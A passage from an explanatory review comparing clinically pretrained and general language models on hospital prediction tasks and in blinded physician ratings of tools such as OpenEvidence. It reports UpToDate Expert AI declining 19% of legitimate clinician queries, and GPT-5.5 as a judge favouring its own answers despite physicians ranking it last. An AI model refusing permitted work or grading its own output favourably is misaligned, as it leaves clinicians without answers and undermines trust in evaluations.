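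All the test notes in the main results date from 2024, after the pretraining data ends. This is a harder and fairer test than a random sample because medical practice and documentation change over time. NYUTron's readmission score was 84.1% on notes from its training period and 80.2% on later ones.

### Lang1 against larger general models

The table gives the mean AUROC over the five tasks, in percent, with the lowest and highest task scores.

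| Model | Parameters | Labelled training | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | 1 billion | yes | 85.2 | 76.7–95.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | yes (LoRA) | 80.5 | 70.4–91.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | no | 72.5 | 60.4–94.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | yes | 72.4 | 64.4–78.8 |
| GPT-4o | not public | no | 59.5 | 49.4–69.8 |

The comparison with Llama 3.2 1B comes closest to isolating the effect of the notes. The two models are about the same size and learned from the same labels, and Lang1 scored 12.8 points higher. Llama was pretrained on about 9 trillion tokens of general text, nearly 30 times as many as Lang1. The comparison is still imperfect because neither model started from the other and their pretraining differed in more than the notes.

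Greater size made up for much of the lack of clinical notes in pretraining. The 70B model, a Llama that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model, beat the 1B Llama by 8.1 points and finished 4.7 points behind Lang1. The team fine-tuned it with LoRA to save memory but trained every weight of the smaller models, so full fine-tuning of the 70B model might have narrowed its gap with Lang1. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in the first version of the paper that Lang1 led larger fine-tuned models by 3.6 to 6.8 points.

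The widely quoted comparison with DeepSeek R1, a model 671 times larger, is much weaker evidence. Only Lang1 had trained on the outcomes, so the 12.7-point gap combines the effects of labels and clinical pretraining. GPT-4o's score may also be too low because the team couldn't see its probabilities and instead asked for ten answers per patient and counted them. On a yes-or-no question this gives only 11 possible scores, and the AUROC gives half credit when a patient with the outcome ties with one without it.

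Lang1-7B was only marginally better than Lang1-1B. Lang1 was also only slightly better on average than NYUTron, which has about a tenth as many parameters as Lang1-1B and had trained on far fewer notes. For these five predictions, a small model with clinical pretraining and plenty of labels seems to extract most of the useful information in a short piece of a note. Lang1 is more convenient, though, because one copy can do all five tasks with scores within a point of five separate copies.

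### Prediction needed labelled outcomes

The team saved versions of Lang1 during pretraining and tested them before any training on labelled data. Reading-comprehension scores rose as the model saw more text, but AUROC on the hospital tasks stayed near or below 50% throughout. General instruction tuning made no difference, so ignoring the question does not fully explain the low AUROC.

A likely reason is that the notes don't contain the answers. A doctor signs the discharge note before anyone knows whether the patient will return, so learning to predict the next word of that note teaches the model nothing about readmission. Labelled examples supply the link between the note and the outcome.

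This finding applies to the small Lang1 models, not to every model without labels. DeepSeek R1 reached 60.4% to 71.1% on four of the tasks and 94.2% on death in hospital, only 1.7 points below the fine-tuned Lang1-1B. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the medical literature and case reports on the web cover the warning signs of death well. Those sources offer little information on whether an insurer will reject a claim at one New York hospital.

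### Notes reduced the number of labels

Models pretrained on clinical notes performed better with the same number of labelled examples. Jiang and colleagues trained Lang1 and other models for the readmission task on between 100 and 362,259 labelled discharge notes. With 100 notes, Lang1-1B did better than general models of similar size that had been pretrained on far more text. With 362,259, it scored 4.7 points higher than a copy that started from random weights.

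The experiment also tested whether published medical text could replace notes. Bio-Medical-Llama-3.2-1B is Llama 3.2 1B with further pretraining on biomedical text. Lang1 outscored it at every number of labeled examples, and the gap was largest, 17.9 points, with 100. This agrees with NYUTron's result. It also helps explain why most of Jeong and colleagues' comparisons on clinical notes ended in ties after task training, since none of their medical models was known to have been trained mainly on notes.

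Training on medical literature still had some benefit. When the team fine-tuned one copy of each model on all five tasks together, Llama 3.2 1B lost 10.4 points compared with using a separate copy for each task, Bio-Medical-Llama lost 3.4, and Lang1 lost 0.4.

For a fixed amount of training text, the team got higher scores by using a larger share of it for fine-tuning on labelled notes and less for pretraining. This held for every amount they tried. Pretraining still matters because labelled notes run out before unlabelled ones. A hospital can have hundreds of thousands of discharge notes with a known readmission outcome, but it may have only a few hundred patients with a rare complication.

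### How far the Lang1 result reaches

Four of the five tasks are mainly about planning, coding and payment, and the fifth, predicting death, needs only a single number as output. None of the five requires the model to explain a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or answer a patient. Lang1's lead is therefore weak evidence about how models compare in the conversations that HealthBench covers or in summarising charts.

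The team cut every note to 512 tokens before fine-tuning, to keep the comparison with NYUTron fair. The discharge notes average about 1,000 words and 512 tokens is roughly 380 words, so the models usually saw a little over a third of each note. This removes an advantage of large general models, which can process the whole note and often many earlier ones. Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference when they tested models on full-length notes without labelled training, but they did not report fine-tuning any model on full-length notes.

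The home hospital also supplied nearly all the data. Lang1 trained on 20 years of notes from the same hospital system whose patients it was tested on, so the training and test notes shared templates and abbreviations. The team also tested readmission prediction in MIMIC-III, an older database of records from a Boston hospital, where Lang1-1B again beat Llama 3.2 1B. Labels from New York worked almost as well there as local ones, with a 1.2-point difference. This is good evidence that the ability to predict readmission transfers, though only to one other hospital.

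The study did not fine-tune leading general models such as GPT-4o and the full DeepSeek R1. The largest model it trained on the labels was the 70B one. Since size helped the general models considerably, a much larger one trained on the same labels might have matched Lang1. The paper's conclusion that hospital pretraining "wins" over commercial models and fine-tuned open ones is therefore too strong.

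Kyunghyun Cho, a co-author of both NYU papers, now has a financial interest in the question. He leads Ortet, which launched in September 2026 with a $500 million commitment to build health models, according to Pennic (2026), in *Ortet Launches with $500M from Thoreau to Build Frontier AI Lab*. Outsiders can't check the results on the original notes because the notes are confidential, but the team plans to let trusted researchers submit models for testing on ReMedE.

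### General models without labels

Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with public data in *ClinicRealm*. They compared newer general models, used without any training on labelled examples, with fine-tuned BERT-style models, some of which had hospital notes in their pretraining data. In the main test, the models predicted death in hospital from MIMIC-III notes from the first 24 hours of a stay. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.8% and GPT-5 89.8%, against 88.0% for GatorTron, the best of the fine-tuned clinical models.

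The gap is too small to be conclusive. Only 20 of the 200 test patients died, so an AUROC near 90% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. As in Lang1, though, a large general model predicted death well without labels.

The two studies' results on readmission differ. In *ClinicRealm*, GPT-5 scored 86.3% and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, scored 87.6% on 200 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, both well above GatorTron. In the NYU study, the best model without labels scored no higher than 71.1% on any task except death. *ClinicRealm* counts a death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission, so its task includes an outcome that general models predict well. Positive cases make up 26.5% of its test set, versus about 11% at NYU. *ClinicRealm* also tested newer models. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

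Labels mattered more when the input was a table of laboratory results and vital signs. AdaCare, a network designed for such data, predicted death in MIMIC-IV with an AUROC of 94.3% after training on the full dataset, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5 without labels. With only ten labelled examples, AdaCare dropped to 80.0%, while GPT-4o reached 86.0% with a carefully written prompt that included examples.

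### Adding labels to a large general model

Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, fine-tuned a fairly large general model with no clinical pretraining on hospital outcomes. They took 702 admissions from MIMIC-III and chose a moment during each stay. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote questions from the notes before that moment, such as whether the patient would need dialysis, and answered them from the later notes. This produced 6,400 training questions and 500 test questions.

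The model to train was gpt-oss-120b, and the team adjusted it with LoRA and reinforcement learning. It generated four answers per question, each with some reasoning and a probability p that the event would happen. The reward was the log score, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

reward = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

A prediction of 90% scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it does not. This scoring penalizes overconfidence heavily, so the best strategy is to state the probability that the model's evidence supports.

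| Model | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.9 | 0.199 |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 79.9 | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, no training | 79.5 | 0.146 |
| Always predicting the average rate | not reported | 0.200 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. Before training, gpt-oss-120b scored no better than predicting 24.8% for every question. It could rank patients to some degree, but its probabilities were of little use. Training corrected much of this problem, and the model caught up with GPT-5.

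The trained model's 0.4-point lead over GPT-5 is too small to show which is better, because the 500 test questions come from only about 50 admissions. Gemini's labels may also contain errors, and the researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software ran the training. Still, a ten-point gain from a few thousand labels shows that large general models can still learn from hospital outcomes. GPT-5 might have improved too, but Turtel and colleagues did not train it.

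### Messages from patients with HIV

Clinical pretraining can also hurt performance on text that doesn't come from clinicians. In *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers*, Ma, Achiche and colleagues (2026) tried to identify, from patients' own words, why they might stop taking their HIV medication. With patients and HIV clinicians, they drew up eight categories, such as stigma, side effects, cost or no problem, and four levels of risk, then labelled 13,780 sentences from chatbot conversations, chatbot training material and interviews.

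The team fine-tuned general and clinical models on the same sentences. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The external test used 1,000 sentences from online forums and a Quebec question service.

| Model | Type | Test sentences | External sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | general | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| BioBERT | biomedical literature | 0.81 | 0.65 |
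| BioClinicalBERT | clinical | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Flan-T5-large | general | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Clinical-T5-large | clinical | 0.72 | 0.55 |

The T5 models differ by 11 to 13 points, but part of that gap may come from Flan-T5's general instruction tuning, since Clinical-T5 builds on plain T5. The BERT models are more closely matched. The general BERT model led by two to four points on the test sentences and had no lead on the external ones.

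Ma, Achiche and colleagues report that all these differences are highly significant, including the 0.01 by which BioBERT beat BERT on the external sentences. Those p-values are hard to trust because the team apparently ran the significance test on 300 resampled scores for each model, and with enough resamples any difference becomes significant. The confidence intervals for BERT and BioBERT overlap almost completely (0.61–0.67 and 0.62–0.68).

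It is safer to conclude that clinical pretraining brought no benefit here. The team's explanation is plausible. Patients write informally about parties, travel and shame, and journals and hospital records contain little writing of that kind. The category scores fit this explanation. Clinical-T5-large trailed Flan-T5-large by 0.18 on social problems and 0.16 on thoughts and feelings, but by only 0.05 on health.

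Labeled data helped much more. The best fine-tuned model, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-xl, scored 0.71 on the external sentences. GPT-4.1 scored 0.62 with five examples in the prompt, partly because it often classified a real problem as no problem, a mistake that matters most in a tool meant to find patients who need help.

### Two ways to train on labels

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model only the answer that the developer wants. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also shows it an answer to avoid. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning and reduces

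loss = − log σ( β [ log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad)) ] )

where p is the probability of an answer under the model in training and p₀ its probability before DPO began. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training holds the model near its starting point. The loss falls when the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

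*Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested supervised fine-tuning and DPO on two small general models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Each training set had fewer than 5,000 examples because few hospitals could label more. The scores below are for the model before fine-tuning, then after supervised fine-tuning, then after DPO.

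| Task | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a urinary infection (F1) | 0.63, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.73, 0.97, 0.97 |
| Open-ended exam questions (accuracy) | 7%, 28%, 36% | 22%, 33%, 40% |
| Summarising discharge notes (1 to 5) | 4.11, 4.21, 4.34 | 3.93, 3.98, 4.08 |
| Who should answer a patient's message (F1) | 0.55, 0.58, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.52, 0.66 |
| Whether a message is urgent (F1) | 0.81, 0.79, 0.91 | 0.88, 0.87, 0.85 |

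The abstract gives 0.52 for Mistral after supervised fine-tuning on the question of who should answer, while the results section gives 0.58.

Supervised fine-tuning was enough for the infection task, which has an explicit rule that a diagnosis requires both white cells in the urine and symptoms. After training on 300 examples, the models applied this rule almost perfectly. Supervised fine-tuning barely changed message triage, where the criteria are vaguer. DPO improved triage for Llama, and half of the task for Mistral, but took two to four times as much computing.

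Savage and colleagues think the bad answers help the model recognise more complex patterns. That can't fully explain the triage result, because each question has only two possible answers and the right one already implies the wrong one. DPO may simply make better use of the same labels, or the models may have benefited from more training. The summarising result is weaker still, because GPT-4 both wrote the example summaries and graded the results, so some of the gain may come from imitating GPT-4's style.

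This study used only general models. It shows that a few hundred to a few thousand labels can improve a general model on a clinical task, but not whether a medical model would have needed fewer.

### Filling in pathology forms

Cancer pathologists often have to write their findings twice, once in prose and once as a structured form called a synoptic report, with entries such as tumour size and number of lymph nodes. Rajaganapathy, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Synoptic reporting by summarizing cancer pathology reports using large language models*, had 7,774 reports from the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, for which pathologists had already done both. The team used the completed forms as labels to fine-tune Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, so no extra labelling was needed.

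The team scored how closely the model's entries matched the pathologist's, with 1 being a perfect match. The median score rose from 0.68 before fine-tuning to 1.00 afterwards. When the team checked the entries by hand, it judged 77% correct, which is impressive for such an old model but still leaves almost a quarter wrong.

Accuracy rose only from 70% with a quarter of the labeled training reports to 76% with all of them, and the 13-billion-parameter version was only one or two points better than the smaller one. Report length mattered more. More than half the reports exceeded Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens, so the team split them into pieces, and accuracy was 69% on these long reports against 81% on short ones. A newer general model with a higher limit would avoid the need to split them, without any medical training.

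Hospital policy barred the team from giving Mayo reports to GPT-4o, so they compared the models on 40 public cancer notes from elsewhere, using four of the 22 form entries. The fine-tuned Llama did better on the type of tumour and the side of the body, and GPT-4o on the tumour's site and the procedure. So the advantage of local labels shrank once the notes came from another hospital, although the sample is too small to say by how much.

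### What labels and clinical pretraining each contribute

Labelled data helps most when the right answer depends on something a general model can't know or infer from the text alone. This may be a later event, such as readmission, or a local convention, such as the layout of a form or a committee's definition of medium risk. Labelled data improved both general and clinical models with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. The gains were smaller on tasks where general models already did well, such as predicting death in hospital.

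The evidence supports clinical pretraining for predictions from hospital notes, especially when labels are few, but only when the pretraining text also consists of notes. It did not help with patients' messages, and the pathology and DPO studies did not test it, so there is no evidence here that a hospital should pay extra for a medical model to fill in forms or sort messages.

Hospitals that want clinical pretraining can continue pretraining an open general model instead of starting from scratch. This takes less compute, though Jiang and colleagues found that its gains level off sooner. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) describes a method that writes the coded events in a patient's record as ordinary words, so that a general model can use what it has already learned about them. Continued pretraining of a Mistral model on such records took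 85 GPU-hours, compared with about 46,000 for Lang1-1B, and fine-tuning it to predict death in intensive care took another 26. Both steps improved the predictions. The adapted model needed 301 milliseconds per patient, against 8.8 for a small network built for medical codes, a difference that a doctor waiting for one prediction would hardly notice.

The NYUTron team recommended that hospitals with little computing power start with a model someone else has pretrained, preferably on clinical text, and fine-tune it on local labels. The later results support that advice, though a large general model is now a serious alternative starting point.

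## Clinicians' blinded ratings of clinical tools and general models

Most questions that clinicians ask at work cannot be scored against a known outcome, as a readmission forecast can, because a correct reply may still be incomplete or too muddled to use. Researchers therefore ask clinicians to rate answers without telling them which system produced each one. Two such studies appeared in June 2026 and reached opposite conclusions about the same commercial product, OpenEvidence.

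### What the products contain

OpenEvidence is a search engine and chatbot for clinicians that draws its answers from medical journals. By September 2026 it had 1.12 million verified US clinicians as users, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. UpToDate Expert AI is a similar assistant, also based on retrieval, from Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns the reference work UpToDate.

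Neither company discloses its base models. OpenEvidence describes its system as a group of medical models for different specialties, with a central model that sends each question to the most suitable one. For such a product, the earlier subtraction has more unknowns:

product score = base score + effect of adaptation + effect of retrieval + effect of instructions and interface

Outsiders can't test a clinical tool's base model alone, so they can't separate its effect from those of medical fine-tuning and journal access. If OpenEvidence beats GPT-5.5, the reason may be better journal access rather than fine-tuning.

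### The NYU study

Researchers from the NYU Langone group that built Lang1 published the comparison in which general models did better than clinical tools. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) originally tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results given here are from the version that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, which uses newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and includes an additional test.

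Researchers compared general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench prompts and 100 real queries that NYU clinicians had typed into the hospital's secure version of GPT. The general models outperformed both tools on all three sets.

The real queries are the most informative test because physicians rated the answers. Twelve US physicians scored them from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written each one. Three randomly chosen raters scored each answer, giving 300 ratings per system. The test also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results.

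| System | Mean score (1 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All the significant differences were between the top three systems and the bottom three. Each of the 12 physicians also ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

The physicians agreed much less on individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.10 to 0.20. Their scores were within one point 89% to 95% of the time, but that is to be expected on a four-point scale when most answers get a 3 or a 4. The averages are much more reliable than any single rating.

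UpToDate may have scored lower than the general models because it declined to answer 19% of the queries, while they and OpenEvidence declined 1% to 3%. If the physicians gave every refusal the minimum score of 1, UpToDate's remaining answers averaged about 3.7, about the same as the general models. Refusals are a different problem from bad answers, though a doctor with an urgent question would still count them as failures.

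OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84, and the team concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. The raters' comments only partly support this. The team sorted 101 comments on low-scoring answers by type of error. OpenEvidence accounted for 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers, but also for 12 of the 33 about missing safety-critical information, compared with two to four for each general model. These counts aren't error rates, because comments were optional and the team chose the categories afterwards. In the formal comparison, no system produced significantly more harmful content than the others (P = 0.55).

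### What the reviewers and the companies objected to

The original submission included only MedQA and HealthBench, not the real queries, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the sole grader of the HealthBench answers, and OpenAI had also created HealthBench and GPT-5, one of the models tested. One reviewer called this "epistemic circularity". Even without leaked answers, a model may do well because the same company's ideas of a good answer shaped the model, the test and the grader.

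In response, the team added the physicians' ratings and replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three general models that the study was testing. A vote stops any one model from raising its own score alone, but it can't remove a preference that all three share. The reviewer called the panel a reasonable fix that left some circularity, and asked the team to treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence. The team agreed and described HealthBench as supplementary.

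The reviewer also objected that the researchers had typed questions to the clinical tools into a web browser but sent them to the general models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program query a model directly. A browser version can have its own hidden instructions, length limits and formatting. The team replied that the clinical tools offered no public API. They declined the reviewer's suggestion to match the length or format of the answers, arguing that formatting is part of what a clinician gets from the product. That argument is good for choosing a product but weaker for explaining why one product scored higher.

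Contamination was another concern, since MedQA and HealthBench are public. A second reviewer pointed out that such tests partly measure how new a model is, which favours companies that update often. The testing dates add to this problem, because the clinical tools answered the public questions between September and November 2025 and the general models answered them in February 2026. The team tested both kinds of system in the same month only for the real queries, which were never public.

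The reviewer also thought the paper overreached, especially in suggesting that specialisation doesn't help. The team dropped its pooled comparison of two clinical tools with three general models and limited the conclusion to "particular tasks".

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence wrote to the editors demanding a retraction and a public apology. The company claimed that the NYU researchers had asked for an API to power a competing in-house assistant, and that the paper came after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, said the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests.

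The company's main scientific complaint was contamination. It also argued that HealthBench rewards style, citing an answer that scored 20% worse because it lacked a particular email header. Kucharski points out in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence had itself advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam the year before.

Contamination can't explain the result on the private queries. The company complained that the NYU team had not been open about how it chose these queries, and UpToDate called the sample small and impossible to reproduce. This criticism is fair, because the researchers released their scoring rubric and some example questions but not the whole set.

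### The study of OpenEvidence's own queries

According to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), OpenEvidence contacted another group of researchers three days after the NYU paper came out. Less than two weeks later, that group had a preprint with the opposite result.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of 620 questions, called Real-POCQi, that physicians submitted to OpenEvidence in one week of June. A language model lightly reworded the questions to remove identifying details. For questions in their own specialties, 149 US physicians then compared pairs of answers, shown side by side in identical formatting. Each pair came from two systems chosen at random from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The physicians could rate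 one answer somewhat or much better, or the two about equal.

The score is the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

The score runs from −100% for a system that always loses to 100% for one that always wins. Ties count only in the denominator. In the main analysis, physicians saw the text without citations.

| Dimension | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
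|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | −19.4 | −13.7 | 3.5 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | −22.1 | −14.1 | −2.7 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | −30.2 | −3.8 | 3.1 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | −18.0 | −8.6 | 0.5 |

OpenEvidence led on every dimension, by 25 to 39 percentage points. On accuracy, physicians preferred it to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and saw no difference in the remaining 40%. Many of the preferences were mild, and OpenEvidence's accuracy lead fell to 9.6 points when Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" ratings.

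Answer length explains part of GPT-5.5's last place. Its answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of comparisons, and in the few where it was longer, it came out about even on accuracy. OpenEvidence still led by 17.2 points on accuracy when its answer was the shorter one, so length doesn't explain its lead.

A third of the physicians also saw citations, which increased OpenEvidence's lead on verifiability from 26.2 to 59.7 points. This could reflect better sources, but citation style can also reveal which system wrote an answer. For that reason, the researchers made the text-only comparison the main one, although physicians in that comparison had to judge the quality of sources they couldn't see listed.

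Despite its size, the survey has weaknesses. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and paid the physicians. Of the 12,000 physicians it emailed, 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of the raters had OpenEvidence accounts, and they gave it a larger accuracy lead than the other raters did (33.8 points versus 22.6). The median time per comparison was 127 seconds, which is not long to read two answers and rate them on five dimensions. Agreement between physicians was again modest. Weighted kappa, where 0 also means chance agreement, ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 on four dimensions and was 0.09 on verifiability.

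The researchers did guard the analysis itself against bias. None of them is affiliated with OpenEvidence, they set the statistical plan in advance, and Feng ran the analysis without knowing which system was which. They have also published all the questions, answers and ratings, so anyone can recheck them.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | NYU study, real queries | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | 100 typed into NYU's own GPT | 620 typed into OpenEvidence |
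| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Browser, February 2026 | API, June 2026 |
| Raters | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Method | Each answer scored from 1 to 4 | Two answers compared side by side |
| Interests | The group builds its own clinical models | OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the raters |

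Clinicians choose a tool to suit the question, so each set of queries may favour the system it was written for. Adam Rodman, a physician who took part in neither study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU questions were short and the OpenEvidence ones far longer. That is hard to reconcile with the random sample of 20 questions in Feng and colleagues' paper, each no longer than one sentence.

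HealthBench gives a rough check on the effect of the questions' origin, because its questions came from neither NYU hospital staff nor OpenEvidence users. Feng and colleagues had physicians rate answers to 187 of them. OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, by 14.1 points instead of 24.7, with a wide margin of error (3 to 25 points). The origin of the questions may therefore explain some of its lead, but probably not all of it.

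In the NYU study, OpenEvidence trailed the general models on HealthBench, where language models checked its answers against OpenAI's criteria. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians compared answers to HealthBench questions directly and preferred OpenEvidence. The grading method is probably another cause of the conflicting results, although the studies also used different question samples and product releases.

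Newer general models can't explain OpenEvidence's better result in the later survey, since they would have been harder to beat. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in both studies, though NYU used a preview release. It scored 0.38 points above OpenEvidence at NYU and lost to it in the later survey. OpenEvidence had four more months of development by June, but it publishes no version numbers that would show what had changed.

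The method of access may have mattered as much. Feng and colleagues used the API because copying text from a web page can cut it off or scramble its formatting. The NYU team had to copy answers by hand, and disorganisation was the complaint that distinguished OpenEvidence from the other systems. Any effect of access method remains a guess, because nobody has tested the same questions both ways in the same week with the same raters.

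The raters may also have looked for different things. A specialist comparing two answers to a question from their own field can spot what one leaves out, while someone scoring a single answer may be swayed more by how well it reads. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher quoted by Spichak, thinks the overall ratings at NYU favoured general models because those models are more fluent.

I would not rank either study above the other, and a hospital should not choose a supplier based on only one of them. No vendor chose the questions in the NYU study, but its sample is small and private. Real-POCQi is larger and open to inspection, but a company whose product was being tested supplied the questions and paid the raters.

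### Language models as graders

Physicians' ratings are slow and expensive, so most studies of open-ended answers use a language model as the judge. Feng and colleagues tested this shortcut by giving GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same pairs of answers that the physicians had seen. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau. With four systems there are six pairs to put in order, and

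tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

A tau of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. Averaged over the five dimensions, tau was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers on accuracy and clinical utility, although the physicians had ranked it last. Combining the three judges into a jury gave a tau of −0.067, lower than Gemini or Claude alone.

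These figures somewhat understate the judges' performance. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so a judge that reversed the two would lose points over a near tie. The judges also generally ranked OpenEvidence first, as the physicians did. Language-model judges therefore don't always mark clinical tools down, and the low HealthBench scores in the NYU study may be due more to the criteria or the older release.

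Absolute scores are even less reliable. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which different language models scoring the same material agreed little more than they would by chance (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.042), though each was consistent with itself. Similarly, in the MeditronFO study, two graders' scores for the same HealthBench answers differed by nearly ten points. Using one judge for both models of a matched pair cancels out the judge's general strictness, but not any bias toward its own style. That bias matters because many medical models learned by imitating a general model that may belong to the judge's family.

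### Harm in real consultations

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) had specialists decide in advance which actions were right. The benchmark starts from 100 electronic consultations, in which a physician wrote to a specialist for advice, and adds 1,000 variants with altered details. For each case, physicians listed possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Specialists then rated all 4,249 actions by how far the benefit outweighed the harm, giving 12,747 ratings. A system can fail by recommending a harmful action or by leaving out a necessary one.

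A reviewer of the NYU paper noted that in the first version, from December 2025, a clinical tool very narrowly beat the best general model. The gap is wider in the July 2026 version. Wu and colleagues tested four clinical tools that use retrieval, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. Palmer reports that the tools' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The differences among the four clinical tools were not significant.

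More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. When Wu and colleagues added a prompt that encouraged complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse. The clinical tools stayed ahead under every prompt, but part of their advantage seems to come from listing more of the necessary steps without being told to.

The companies had some opportunity to prepare. The researchers first tested the clinical products by hand on 100 cases and shared each company's results with it. They then published sample cases, the scoring rubric and their code before the companies provided API access. The products scored higher through the API than by hand wherever both results existed, though the tests took place on different dates.

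To check for memorised answers, Wu and colleagues deliberately trained two models on the public cases. Both became nearly perfect on those cases but not on the private ones, and none of the tested systems showed that pattern. This is good evidence against memorisation, but weaker evidence against a company adjusting its product to give the complete answers the rubric rewards, because that would raise both public and private scores.

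OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, made a related complaint after Doximity ranked first. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that he objected to letting systems with perfect memories ask for "re-tests". UpToDate does not appear in the results, and its owner told Palmer that it evaluates each request for API access carefully.

Even so, NOHARM is stronger evidence in favor of clinical products than Real-POCQi, because academic researchers chose the cases and four competing companies' tools all did better than the general models. But like the other comparisons of whole products, it provides little evidence about fine-tuning.

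Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 physicians, who each wrote management plans for six cases. Physicians did better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources alone, but still scored below many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out useful recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. On average they exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it. The study used written cases, which provide a different kind of evidence from trials in clinics.

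### Vendors' own tests

CLEVER, a blinded comparison by the medical software company John Snow Labs, evaluates something closer to a trained model than to a whole product. Physicians preferred the company's 8-billion-parameter medical model to GPT-4o on summaries of clinical text. The result suggests that a small specialised model can compete on a narrow task. But the two models differ in more than their medical training, and the company was evaluating its own product against a general model that is now old.

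OpenEvidence released four new models in September 2026. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, the most advanced, Darwin, answered all 660 questions in a MedQA test correctly. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, or two to six fewer correct answers than Darwin. MedQA is now saturated and can no longer show whether medical specialisation helps the best systems.

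The announcement seems at odds with the company's position two months earlier, when Nadler told Palmer that researchers who wanted API access would have to avoid multiple-choice benchmarks. OpenEvidence cautioned that such tests measure a model working alone, while clinicians use these tools to support their own judgment. It also reported that Darwin beat the same three general models on MedXpertQA, HealthBench Professional and NOHARM, which leave more room for differences between models. Only selected partners and researchers can use Darwin so far, so most outsiders can't check those results.

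## What medical fine-tuning can damage

Most of the results so far measure what medical training adds, but that training can also weaken abilities the base model already had. A developer who tests only medical knowledge won't notice the loss. Researchers have found weaker general skills, weaker refusals, invented facts, and bad behaviour learned from bad data. Not all of their studies compared the medical model with its own base model, so some of these problems may have existed before the medical training.

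### Forgetting general skills

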